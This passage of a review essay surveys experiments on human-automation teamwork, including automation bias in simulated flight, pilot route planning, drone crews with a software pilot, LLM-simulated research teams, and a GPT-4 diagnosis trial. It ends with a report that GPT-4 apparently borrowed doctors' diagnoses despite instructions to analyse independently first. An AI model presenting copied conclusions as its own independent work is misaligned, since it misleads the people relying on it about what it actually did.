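On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Among the aided students, those who expected more wrong advice made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Skitka describes the reverse, that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations are with the aid's estimated failures. Some suspicion apparently helped, though the average student was already suspicious and still missed 41% of the unannounced events.

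Handing responsibility to the aid may have mattered more. Students who felt the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. The correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and around 0.6 for commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so their answers may describe how they had worked rather than explain it.

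### Why people follow wrong advice

The aided students followed the wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, and only one student never did. They might have acted without looking at the gauges, in which case people need a reason to check. Or they might have looked at the gauges and believed the aid instead, in which case people need help judging which source to trust.

Skitka tested this by giving another 70 students a written scenario in which they could not overlook the gauges. They imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

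Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. Some favoured the computer and others the gauges, but when one source was more reliable, the great majority chose it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they act before checking the other instruments.

In terms of the formula for duplicated tasks, these students reconciled conflicting answers well once they had both. The problem in the simulator was that many of them apparently never got a second answer. Displaying the aid's message next to the gauge reading might therefore prevent more errors than a general warning not to trust the aid. But the scenario made reconciliation unusually easy, because the students had no aircraft to fly and knew how often each source was right, which a real crew seldom knows.

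### Adding a second person

A second person could also supply the missing check. Skitka tested this with 144 students: 48 flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice six times, this time over four flights.

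Earlier research suggested that people often do better at familiar tasks when others are present, but that social loafing could cancel out that benefit. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The experiment also tested three kinds of training and a reminder. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's advice against the instruments, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group was also required to check the advice, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every message.

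Across all conditions, the crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either. Training affected only commission errors:

| Training | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the advice | 3.84 |
| Students must check the advice | 3.31 |
| Students must check and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

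Explaining the errors seems to have helped, since Skitka found no significant benefit from the instruction alone. Even the best-trained group followed wrong advice 43% of the time. Training may have left omission errors unchanged because a message at least gives people something to check, whereas nothing on the aid's display shows that it has missed an event. To catch a missed event, people have to watch all the instruments constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce.

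The difference was not significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the second person. With 48 crews of each size and this much variation between them, the averages would have had to differ by about 0.7 of an error to reach significance. An independent second observer would have made a bigger difference than that. If one person misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two people whose misses are unrelated would both miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The average would then fall from 1.85 errors to about 0.6, a drop the experiment could hardly have missed.

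The co-pilots may have relied on the aid just as the pilots did, left the monitoring to the pilot, or been too busy with their multiplication. They may also have noticed a problem without speaking up, which a count of the pilot's button presses would not reveal. Skitka's results can't separate these explanations. The multiplication makes this a harsh test for the co-pilots, though real co-pilots have other work too.

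The participants were also students with a few minutes' practice, whereas professional crews have procedures for cross-checking. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion simulator study with professional pilots, probably the one that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews despite their training and experience. But every crew had two pilots, so the study can't show how many more errors a pilot would have made alone.

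Both experiments added a second human who saw the same screen and aid. A second machine might not become bored or leave the work to its partner, but its errors could still correlate with the first machine's if both used the same faulty sensor.

### Planning a route around a storm

Monitoring tasks usually have one correct response, but route planning may have several acceptable answers, because a pilot has to weigh safety against time and fuel. The computer's proposal can also affect which other routes the pilot thinks of.

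Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to change the route of an aircraft already in the air. They could see current and forecast weather on a map, along with the fuel and time that each route would require. Layton and his co-authors assigned ten pilots at random to each of three tools:

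- With the sketching tool, the pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the constraints tool, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic tool, the computer proposed a route at the start, using limits of no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could then change the limits or sketch another route.

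All three tools involved some joint work, because the pilot and the computer dealt with the same plan and the pilot could respond to each result. The sketching tool also split the task, with the pilot choosing the route and the computer doing the calculations. None of the tools required the pilot to finish a route before seeing the computer's, so the experiment did not test what happens when the pilot and the computer do the same task fully independently.

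All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the first, they all went north around a line of thunderstorms. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints tool and nine of the ten with the automatic tool chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten with the sketching tool chose it, while six stayed farther north. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

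Layton and colleagues trace the difference to what the pilots looked at. The sketching pilots drew their routes leg by leg, which led them to zoom in where they had to decide whether to turn south. There they could see how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm, and some began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and decided it was fine. The computer's route was acceptable, so the case shows that the tools changed the pilots' reasoning, but not that either group made a mistake.

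The researchers did not predict this result. They expected suggestions to make people think less about uncertainty, but did not foresee that this would matter in the first case. They thought that, when designing the scenario, they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots.

In the second case, the computer's search helped pilots. They could go north or south of a storm, and the southern side looked easier on the weather map but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots with the automatic tool and nine with the constraints tool went north. The computer included the wind in every calculation, which protected pilots who might not have checked it themselves.

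### When the computer proposed a poor route

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio on a summer day, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some rose to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With limits of no turbulence and no rain, the computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The computer ignored that risk because it treated the forecast, which showed the gap open, as certain. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the computer found a better route to the west.

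The automatic tool displayed the eastern route immediately. Pilots with the constraints tool saw it only if they asked for a route with the strictest limits, and those with the sketching tool could reach it only by drawing it themselves.

| Tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
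| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nine of the pilots with the automatic tool worked out an alternative, more than in either other group, and four still chose the poor route. Several examined a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence on its last third. They then went back to the computer's proposal, apparently without considering what the storms on either side of it might do. One of them said afterwards that he preferred a western route to the one he had chosen.

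The psychologist Amos Tversky called this strategy elimination by aspects. The decision-maker rejects an option because it fails on one point, without comparing its overall merits with those of the alternatives. This favours a default, such as the computer's route, which was there from the start, because people look for reasons to reject the alternatives and then accept whatever remains.

Pilots could make the same mistake without any suggestion. One sketching pilot chose each leg by looking only at the weather just ahead and ended up with the poor eastern route. Like the pilot with the automatic tool, he later said that the western route was better. Another sketching pilot went east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. His route is one of the nine other choices listed for the sketching group in the table, so not all nine were good plans.

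The final case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, involved one isolated storm and fewer plausible routes. Seven pilots with the automatic tool went north as the computer proposed, compared with five in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Pilots also disagreed on whether saving three minutes was worth passing the storm on the side it was moving towards, so those who rejected the computer's route could have been acting on a preference rather than catching an error.

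### Who should propose first

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts match that ratio, but they are four pilots and one. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The first case gives much stronger evidence that a computer's proposal changes what pilots choose. The evidence that it leads them to choose badly is suggestive, and the pilots' recorded reasoning makes that effect more plausible than the counts alone would.

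The experiment is also weaker evidence about the effect of who goes first than it may seem, because the sketching pilots never received a route from the computer. A fairer test of timing is to compare the other two tools, which used the same search program. Three pilots chose the poor route with one of these tools and four with the other. Pilots with the constraints tool often asked the computer for a route before drawing one, so the computer often went first for them too. The cases also came in a fixed order. By the third case, pilots with the automatic tool had already received two reasonable proposals, which may have made them more willing to accept the next.

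Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, later summarized the results for both pilots and dispatchers. They concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation and evaluate other solutions, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Repeating the experiment with dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots. But the summary does not give separate counts for the dispatchers, so it does not make the estimate of four against one more precise.

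Whether the computer should propose first depends partly on how often it is wrong. In the second case, the automatic tool saved four pilots in ten from a detour of about eight minutes. In the third, it led three more pilots in ten to a poor route than the sketching tool did. Suppose these rates were exact and every flight resembled one of these two cases. If the computer proposed a poor route on one flight in 100, letting it propose first would prevent about 130 short detours for each extra poor route. If it proposed a poor route on one flight in ten, letting it propose first would prevent only 12. An airline might accept the first result if a crew could still turn away from the storm later, but the second looks much worse. Groups of ten pilots are far too small to establish these rates, but the calculation shows why a single rule about who proposes first is unlikely to suit every program.

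The pilot could instead choose a route before the computer reveals its own. Experiments on medical diagnosis have tested a similar order. In the flight-planning task, the pilot would have looked closely at the weather before the computer's proposal could narrow the search, and the computer could still have pointed out a faster route. But someone would then have to choose between the two routes, and nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool had looked at alternatives, yet four of them still chose badly. Skitka's students settled such conflicts well, but they knew how reliable each source was. The pilots had to judge the routes themselves, and some gave too much weight to turbulence and too little to the uncertain forecast.

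Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead show the best route on each side of a storm. Having to compare the routes might lead the pilot to look more closely at the weather. They also propose a warning when any route comes too close to a developing storm, so that the computer could catch some of the pilot's errors. They tested neither idea, and they caution that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one. A newer program might allow for uncertain forecasts and so avoid the error in the third case, but it could still have other weaknesses its designers did not foresee.

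*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two ways of supporting pilots' decisions. One is to recommend a decision, which encourages the pilot to start from the answer and reason backwards. The other is continuous support, in which the system helps the pilot evaluate the surroundings throughout the flight, even when nothing is wrong. It gives no recommendations, to avoid biasing the pilot. Leaving out recommendations removes the default that attracted some of the pilots in the third case. However, designers still have to choose which information to make prominent, and this can matter a lot. In the first case, the sketching pilots thought about the uncertain forecast because drawing the route had brought the right part of the map onto the screen.

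## Experiments on coordination in mixed teams

The flight-simulation experiments counted errors but measured little of the effort of working together. Other experiments measure that effort through the messages team members send, the work they duplicate and how they recover when something goes wrong. In some, people direct autonomous vehicles. In others, a program fills one of the crew roles, and in one recent study a language model plays every human member. Most of these experiments score speed or output, so they are better evidence about the effort coordination takes than about the errors it catches.

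### Dividing vehicles by type or by operator

In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared two ways of dividing nine unmanned vehicles among three operators in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each operator had either all the vehicles of one type or one of every type. When unidentified contacts appeared on a map, an operator had to send a scout vehicle to identify each one as friendly or a threat. Someone then sent a rescue vehicle to drop aid or a tactical vehicle to neutralise the threat. The vehicles travelled by themselves, but on arrival the operator did the job by hand, for example by aiming the aid package.

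All the team members were people. The "agents" in the paper's title are the vehicles, which carried out commands and played no part in assigning tasks, so the results apply to a machine partner only by analogy.

In a functional team, each operator controlled one type of vehicle, so the task was split into fixed parts and one person did all the scouting. In a divisional team, each operator could handle a contact from start to finish, so the three had to keep agreeing on who would take which one. Ten teams tried both structures. Each session had 16 contacts, which appeared either 30 seconds apart or in two bursts. The researchers measured the average time from a contact's appearance until someone had dealt with it.

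Functional teams were faster overall. They did better with steady arrivals, while divisional teams did better with erratic ones. A burst of contacts creates a queue for the only person with scout vehicles, whereas in a divisional team anyone can start on the next contact. Gao and colleagues conclude that the divisional structure copes better with uncertainty but is slower overall. The test statistic and the probability they print for the overall difference don't match, so the strength of that result is unclear. Their counts of conflicts between operators are firmer:

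| Average per session | Functional | Divisional |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles assigned to the same contact | 9.75 | 16.65 |
| Two operators trying to do the same job at a contact | 0 | 3.40 |

The second kind of conflict never occurred in functional teams, where only one person had the right vehicle for each job. The first kind could still occur, presumably when the rescue and tactical operators both set out before the scout had identified the contact.

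This duplicated work gives the team no protection against error. The second vehicle arrives to find the contact taken, so nobody compares two identifications, as they would if two people did the same task as a check.

The logs show that operators lost time by duplicating each other's work and leaving vehicles idle. In one exchange, two operators both claimed contact 1, and the third, whom nobody had put in charge, sent one of them to contact 2. At another point, contact 5 had no vehicle, and one operator's three vehicles were all busy while the other two operators had five idle vehicles between them. One of those two had just sent vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already claimed.

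More conversation might have prevented this. In teams that sent more chat messages, contacts waited less time for a vehicle (a correlation of −0.43), and teams with shorter waits finished faster (0.39). But the number of messages did not correlate significantly with completion time. If messages helped only by shortening the wait, these two figures would imply a weak correlation, about −0.17, between messages and completion time. Well-organised teams may also talk more, so the messages may not have caused the shorter waits.

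An earlier experiment by MacMillan and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues cite, found the opposite in six-person military teams. Teams that needed less coordination and communicated less did better. The two findings are compatible because a team can send few messages either because it has little to settle or because it is failing to settle what it needs to.

### Showing operators what others have claimed

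If operators talk mainly to find out who is doing what, a display could show them instead. In their second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested two tools for this with 24 new teams, all divisional. One tool shrank the icon of any claimed contact and turned it white. The other listed unclaimed contacts. Each team worked once with neither tool, once with each alone and once with both.

| Average | Neither | Icons | List | Both |
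|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a contact (seconds) | 292 | 277 | 262 | 242 |
| Vehicle travel time (seconds) | 47.8 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Time spent viewing others' vehicles (seconds) | 261 | 232 | 225 | 206 |
| Chat messages | 13.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |

With both tools, teams dealt with contacts 17% faster and sent 64% fewer messages. The largest drop was in messages reporting what the sender was doing or about to do. The operators' workload fell by only four points.

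The tools also reduced duplicated work, but that may not be the main reason teams were faster. The icons reduced conflicts about as much as both tools together, and the list hardly reduced them at all, yet teams were faster with the list than with the icons. The difference was only 15 seconds, which is small compared with the variation between teams. If the difference is real, operators gained more from seeing which contacts still needed someone, and perhaps from choosing a closer vehicle, than from avoiding conflicts. The shorter travel times with the list fit that explanation.

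More information does not always help teams. Gao and colleagues cite Bolstad and Endsley, who found that a simplified shared display helped teams, while full copies of teammates' screens made them perform worse and raised their workload. Some operators with both tools also complained of a cluttered screen, and teams hid the list for about a fifth of the time it was available.

The second experiment had no functional teams, and its times can't be compared with those in the first because it used smaller screens, on which every manual job took longer. It therefore doesn't show whether a well-informed divisional team would match a functional one.

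### Giving orders or sharing out roles

A 2019 doctoral dissertation in psychology reported an experiment on a similar question. Twenty-four participants defended a simulated base with unmanned vehicles, each working with either another person or a program. In the operator-driven team structure, the participant directed the teammate. In the role-driven structure, each partner had a role in the mission. Every participant tried both structures at two levels of mission complexity, in four 30-minute trials.

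Teams did better on every performance measure and had a lower workload in the role-driven structure, probably because a supervisor has to plan the teammate's work as well as their own, while a partner with a standing role can carry on without instructions. Like the functional teams in Gao's experiment, these teams gained from settling in advance who did what. The result supports dividing tasks more than working on them jointly, even though the role-driven structure is called "teaming" in the dissertation.

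Performance did not differ between the human-human and human-machine teams. The human pairs communicated more, and participants rated a human teammate as more trustworthy and more reliable. With only 24 participants divided between the two kinds of team, a moderate difference in performance could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether people needed the extra communication to coordinate with another person, or communicated less with the program because it could make little use of what they told it.

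### A program in the pilot's seat

Nancy Cooke and her colleagues replaced one member of a three-person crew with software. The crew flies a simulated drone and photographs ground targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls heading, height and speed, and the photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator must give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer must agree on a height and speed, and the photographer must report whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text. Each member has a separate role, but they also adjust to each other throughout, so the task involves some joint work that the search-and-rescue simulation lacked.

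*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the software pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory built on ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, it scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues still predicted that it would do better alone than in a team. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong times, give teammates little help and fail to adapt to their differences.

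In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared crews with three kinds of pilot and people in the other seats. Ten crews had the software pilot, ten had an inexperienced human and ten had an experimenter who knew the job well. The crews with the software pilot matched the crews with a novice pilot on the overall mission score but handled individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the expert pilot did better than both on the other measures.

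The first two results can both hold because of how the teams were scored. The mission score combined missed targets, the rate of good photographs and time spent in alarm states. The efficiency score started at 1,000 points and lost one point for each second near the target and 200 for each bad or missed photograph. A crew could therefore get its photographs but lose efficiency points by staying longer near each target while its members worked out height and speed.

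The software pilot may also have been somewhat better or worse than a novice, even though the mission scores were similar. With ten crews of each type, the average scores would have to differ by almost a full standard deviation to be statistically significant in a simple comparison.

### Volunteering information and asking for it

To find out where the coordination differed, the researchers sorted messages into those that push information, by sending it before anyone asks, and those that pull it, by asking for it. For example, a navigator pushes information by sending the pilot a height limit on the way to the target, and a pilot who arrives without the limit pulls it by asking the navigator.

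Pushing information is more efficient than waiting for requests when the sender knows what others need. A request takes at least two messages, and nobody will ask for something they don't know exists, such as the handouts for the Vienna talk. But a crew member who sends everything makes the others search for what matters.

Crews with the software pilot asked for information ("pulling") more than they offered it unasked ("pushing"). All-human crews pushed more than they pulled, and in those crews pushing was associated with better performance. One passive member seems to have changed how the whole crew communicated, because the two people had to adapt their messages to the software's. The researchers call this entrainment.

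Some of the change may have come from people's expectations. In an earlier experiment by the same group, every crew had a human pilot, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in some crews that the pilot was a program. These crews liked their pilot more, felt their workload was lighter and made more suggestions to the pilot, but they planned less and handled targets less efficiently. Comparing a software pilot with a human one therefore tests both the software's abilities and how people behave towards a pilot they believe is a machine. Better software would not necessarily change that behaviour.

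The researchers also measured how regular the communication was by recording who sent a message in each minute and calculating how much of the pattern repeated. Crews with the software pilot had the most rigid pattern and novice crews the least stable one. Crews with the expert pilot fell in between and performed best. These crews also had the most skilled pilot, who could have caused both the pattern and the better results, so the comparison doesn't show whether moderate regularity itself helps. It might, because a crew needs some routine but must be able to drop it.

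The software predates current language models. A newer program would write more fluently, but it would still have to recognise what a teammate will need next and send it in time.

### Recovering from failures

The expert crews also overcame more of the unexpected problems the researchers introduced. The crews with the software pilot overcame about as many as the novice crews did, even though the software pilot coordinated less well at ordinary targets.

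In a later experiment on failures, a hidden person played the software pilot, which let the researchers control how it failed. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, held one or two weeks apart. The crews faced failures of the automated equipment, failures in the pilot's behaviour and simulated cyber-attacks.

The crews handled the attacks poorly and the equipment and pilot failures better. Over the ten missions, their general performance improved, and they pushed more information and pulled less. They also overcame more of the equipment failures, but fewer of the pilot failures. They apparently did not learn from experience with the task to recognise when the pilot had gone wrong. They may have come to rely on the pilot as it became familiar, or the later failures may have been harder. The experiment had no crews that knew their pilot was human, so it can't show whether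 people would have noticed the same lapses in a human colleague.

Crews whose communication became more flexible during a failure tended to do better, but *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2020), a thesis based on two experiments, found mixed results. Crews that reorganised quickly after a failure scored higher on target efficiency but tended to score lower on another performance measure. Crews generally reorganised more after failures, but the increase was smaller in the most effective crews. Effective crews may need only small adjustments, so the amount of change may reflect how badly a failure disrupted a crew as much as how well the crew recovered.

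### Carrying crew resource management over to automation

Airlines had to solve their own coordination problem decades earlier. By the 1970s, aircraft had become so reliable that most accidents involved the crew. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while its crew was distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. The industry responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Instructors teach it alongside flying skills and assess it in full simulated flights.

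The training is based on the assumption that everyone makes mistakes and that the crew's job is to catch them before they matter. In a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Junior crew members also learn to speak up, and captains to listen to them.

In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center propose extending these methods to software. Their approach relies on two-way communication, so that the pilot can add information the system lacks, such as which airport is close to a suitable hospital when a passenger falls ill. It also relies on working agreements, which are packages of goals, procedures and responsibilities that the crew can define in advance and activate quickly. For example,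 the system might follow a route without asking until it detects a hazard, and then need the pilot's approval to continue.

| Skill in a human crew | Proposed counterpart with automation |
|---|---|
| Briefing on the plan and its risks | An interface where the pilot gives the system the plan, alternative airports and any concerns |
| Taking over tasks from an overloaded colleague | An agreement that moves tasks to the system when workload is high |
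| Watching each other for mistakes | The system checks whether the pilot is keeping up, and the pilot can inspect its reasoning |
| Comparing several options | A "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a plan and the system estimates its risk, fuel use and arrival time |
| Speaking up | Set conditions under which the system must raise an alert |
| Dropping a plan that no longer works | The system proposes a change when the benefit passes an agreed threshold |

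Several of these would let the machine catch the pilot's errors, which the flight-simulation experiments did not measure. The scratch pad also lets the pilot propose first, much like the sketching tool that Layton and colleagues gave their pilots.

Shively and colleagues acknowledge that if the system takes over a task because the pilot is overloaded, it has to alert the pilot, which adds to the load. They suggest letting the pilot make the switch with a button or dial, but a busy pilot may not get round to using it. They also ask how software could get the attention of someone who isn't listening, since it can't tap a captain on the shoulder.

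Working agreements let teams coordinate during preparation instead of in flight, which is useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to negotiate. But they cover only situations that someone foresaw, and the drone crews had the most trouble with a cyber-attack, which was unfamiliar to them. For unforeseen situations, the agreement would need a sensible fallback, such as returning the decision to the pilot early enough for the pilot to understand it.

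These are design proposals, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Skitka's results give some reason for caution, because neither a second crew member nor a "Verify" prompt significantly reduced errors. The airline routine demands more than a prompt does, since someone else has to respond and then keep watching. In the fuel example, a program that announced "6,600 kg in tanks" and waited would give the pilot a chance to object, but if the pilot answered "confirmed" out of habit, the mistake would appear to have been checked.

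### Useful work that never reaches the answer

A team can also find the right evidence and still submit the wrong answer. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) examined where teams lose useful work. Their teams used tables of data to answer 38 archaeological questions, such as in which century copper first peaked. Although no people took part, the study is one of the closest here to joint work, because team members shared the data, messages and a draft answer, and decided as they went who would do what.

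Each team had an AI agent and up to two simulated humans. One simulated human was instructed to behave like a data analyst, who checks columns and calculations, and the other like a researcher, who checks whether the answer fits the question. The agent and the simulated humans all ran on the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. The experiment covered 13 set-ups, with three runs of every question in each, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

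Adding colleagues did not by itself improve the agent's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 with the analyst, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both. The three-member team sent more messages than the pairs but scored lowest.

To find out why, Kotalwar and colleagues mapped the acceptable routes to each answer, including the evidence each route needs. Another AI model prepared the maps, and people checked them. A further model then read the record of each session and judged how much of an acceptable route appeared anywhere in the team's work, and how well that work supported the submitted answer.

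The three-member team covered about as much of the necessary ground as the agent alone (0.62 and 0.63 on the first measure), but less of it supported the submitted answer (0.19, down from 0.28, on the second). The drop is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the averages, so the individual sessions matter to the argument. In the copper question, the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to address the request before answering. It continued with its own method and put the first peak in the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th.

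The analyst raised a useful objection, but the team failed to act on it. Duplicated tasks can fail in the same way when their results are reconciled. This team had no separate reconciliation step at which someone had to accept or reject the objection.

### Two supports and their combined effect

Kotalwar and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a shared record, written before the task began, that listed who knew what, who would do what and what evidence the answer needed. The second was a set of approval gates, which blocked certain actions until a named team member approved them. In the full version, the team used the shared record to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. In a simpler version, the researchers assigned the approvers in advance.

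| Team | No support | Shared record only | Assigned gates only | Record and team-chosen gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Combining the record with the assigned gates helped the three-member team most. The record alone added 0.06 and the gates alone added 0.01, while the two together added 0.13. A plausible explanation is that the record lets a team see whose judgement to seek on each point, and the gates make it wait for that judgement. With only one colleague, there is less need to work out whom to ask, and the pairs gained little from having both.

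The standard errors are around 0.05 or 0.06, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Even the best team's score of 0.76, against 0.71 for the agent alone, is weak evidence that having teammates helped. The second trace measure recovered only to 0.23, still below the agent's 0.28. The supports seem to have reversed much of the harm caused by poor coordination, but they did not clearly make a team better than its strongest member.

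They also made coordination take more work. The three-member team went from about 6 messages per session to 18, whereas Gao's tools cut messages by almost two-thirds. Gao's operators needed simple facts that a display could supply, such as whether someone had claimed a contact. Deciding which archaeological evidence counts takes judgement, and the team has to discuss it.

### What simulated humans cannot show

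The same model played every team member, so the simulated analyst and researcher probably shared many of the agent's blind spots. Their instructions specified what to pay attention to but gave them no specialist knowledge. A real archaeologist might contribute far more, so the study may underestimate what a good colleague adds. The design may also have made some objections easier to overlook, because each simulated human could see only its own past actions and the messages, while the agent could see everything the team had done. A person following the work on a shared screen might have repeated a request after seeing that the agent had ignored it.

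Other omissions probably make the approval gates look more effective than they would be in practice. A simulated approver has no other work waiting, and the study did not test whether approvals become careless over weeks of routine requests. People are prone to automation bias and social loafing, and a language model instructed to act as a colleague may not reproduce either at a realistic rate. Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated collaborators reproduced some patterns of real behaviour, but they want records of real people to compare with their simulated ones. Error logs from real work with agents could supply some of these records. The 18 messages are little burden for a simulated team, but each could interrupt two specialists with other work to do and make them more likely to approve the next request without reading it.

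## Experiments on diagnosis, inspection and checking AI output

The flight-planning experiment did not settle whether people do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the computer's. Researchers have since varied the order in experiments with doctors. Other experiments on judgement measure how carefully people inspect work that a machine has already checked, and what happens when a fixed rule chooses between a person's answer and an AI's.

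### Doctor first or AI first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced them.

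The AI was GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI were each supposed to analyse the case independently. The system then listed all the proposed diagnoses in a table, with who had proposed each one and a short critique, to show where the two agreed and disagreed. The doctor could then discuss the case with the system.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two groups. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group could read the AI's analysis before writing their own. The 43 doctors in the doctor-first group answered using ordinary references such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system and decided whether to revise their answers.

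| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, after revision | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders produced augmentation but not synergy. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.) The three-point difference between the orders could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of doctor-first to 8 in favour of AI-first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

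That result doesn't mean the AI-first doctors were better at catching the AI's mistakes. On average the AI diagnosed better than the doctors, so any order that encouraged them to follow it would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analysis and did not count how many of its mistakes the doctors corrected. The pilots' third case did test how people respond to a bad recommendation, because the computer proposed a poor route.

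The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's answers before they consulted the AI. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement to 82% may come from taking a second look. Comparing the AI-first group's result with the 75% also means comparing different doctors.

Consulting the AI sometimes made doctors' answers worse. In the doctor-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All but one of the declines were a single point out of four. But test scores are a poor measure of harm to patients, and a hospital would want to know whether any of the 12 declines involved a dangerous error.

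The doctor-first group, who worked separately first, spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the doctor-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% more than the AI-first average. They chose this comparison after the trial, but it probably gives a better estimate of the time added by having the doctor do the whole job first.

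One exchange shows how visible reasoning can expose an error. The system described a patient as having a fever, although the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A doctor objected that the case didn't mention a fever, and the system corrected itself.

In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, doctors did not do significantly better on the same cases when they had access to ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their own trial to its collaborative design. This is plausible, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. However, 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may account for some of the difference.

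### When the AI borrows the doctor's answer

The instructions told GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. During the sessions, the researchers began to suspect that it was not. They checked 58 transcripts from two of the six cases, 29 from each group, and counted how often the AI's five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's.

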